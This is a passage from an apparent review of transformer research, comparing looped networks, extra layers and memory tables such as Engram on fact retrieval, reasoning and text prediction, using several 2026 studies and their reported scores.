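Running a trained network for longer does not necessarily help either. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped networks to execute a finite-state machine described in the prompt. The networks' answers were all correct after 32 loops, the number used in training, but only 22% were still correct after 64.

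### Time for retrieval and storage for reasoning

More time can thus lead a network to use a model, but networks also use time to retrieve facts. Massoli and colleagues found that networks with eight loops took longer to recall a single fact when they had memorized more of them. With 20,000 people's details memorized, the answer was almost fully readable about halfway through the loops. With 100,000 people, reaching that point took 84% of the loops. The delay came from how the networks were trained, since it disappeared when the researchers rewarded right answers after every loop.

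More storage leads to more retrieval too, judging by how much the Engram networks rely on their tables for facts. But retrieving a phrase may also free layers for other computation, which would explain why Engram's gains appear on reasoning tests. Extra computation may also partly explain why looping raised the MMLU score by ten points in the experiment by Marchenko and colleagues, although loops add no storage. A network may store a fact and still need several steps to find it and match it to one of the options.

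Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, varied time and storage in the same small network. Letting each of its 12 layers run up to three times reduced the error in predicting mathematical text by 22%, more than giving it 36 separate layers did. The 36-layer network was more accurate on commonsense questions, at 52.3% against 50.1%. The researchers then added memory banks, small tables that the network searches by content. These improved the mathematical predictions by up to another 4%. Commonsense accuracy rose to 51.1% when the gates to the memory were open at the start of training, but fell to 47.2% when they were nearly closed. The later layers used the memory most, whereas Engram works best in the early layers, perhaps because recognizing a phrase, as Engram does, requires less context than choosing what to search for.

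The advantage of loops for reasoning is less clear when looped and ordinary networks use the same amount of computation. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared networks that all ran 20 layers in sequence, some by repeating a smaller block of layers. They estimate that running a block r times helps text prediction as much as having r^0.46 times its parameters. Four runs are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks but take as much computation as four. The ordinary networks recalled facts best, as expected, but neither kind was consistently better at reasoning.

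With little training text, extra parameters can even hurt performance. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained networks for ten passes over 100 million words. A network with 48 separate layers fitted this text much better than one with 12, but scored 70.8% on a grammar test, while the 12-layer network scored 75.2%. Running the 12 layers four times raised the score to 76.2%. We would expect these results if the extra parameters were mostly used to memorize the text, but the experiment did not measure memorization directly.

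Standard tests cannot show how much each limit contributes, because most of their questions require both stored facts and several steps. Chains of invented facts are more suitable because researchers can vary the number of facts and the number of steps separately. If Engram's table adds depth, a network with the table should follow longer chains than one without it, even when the table contains none of the facts in those chains.
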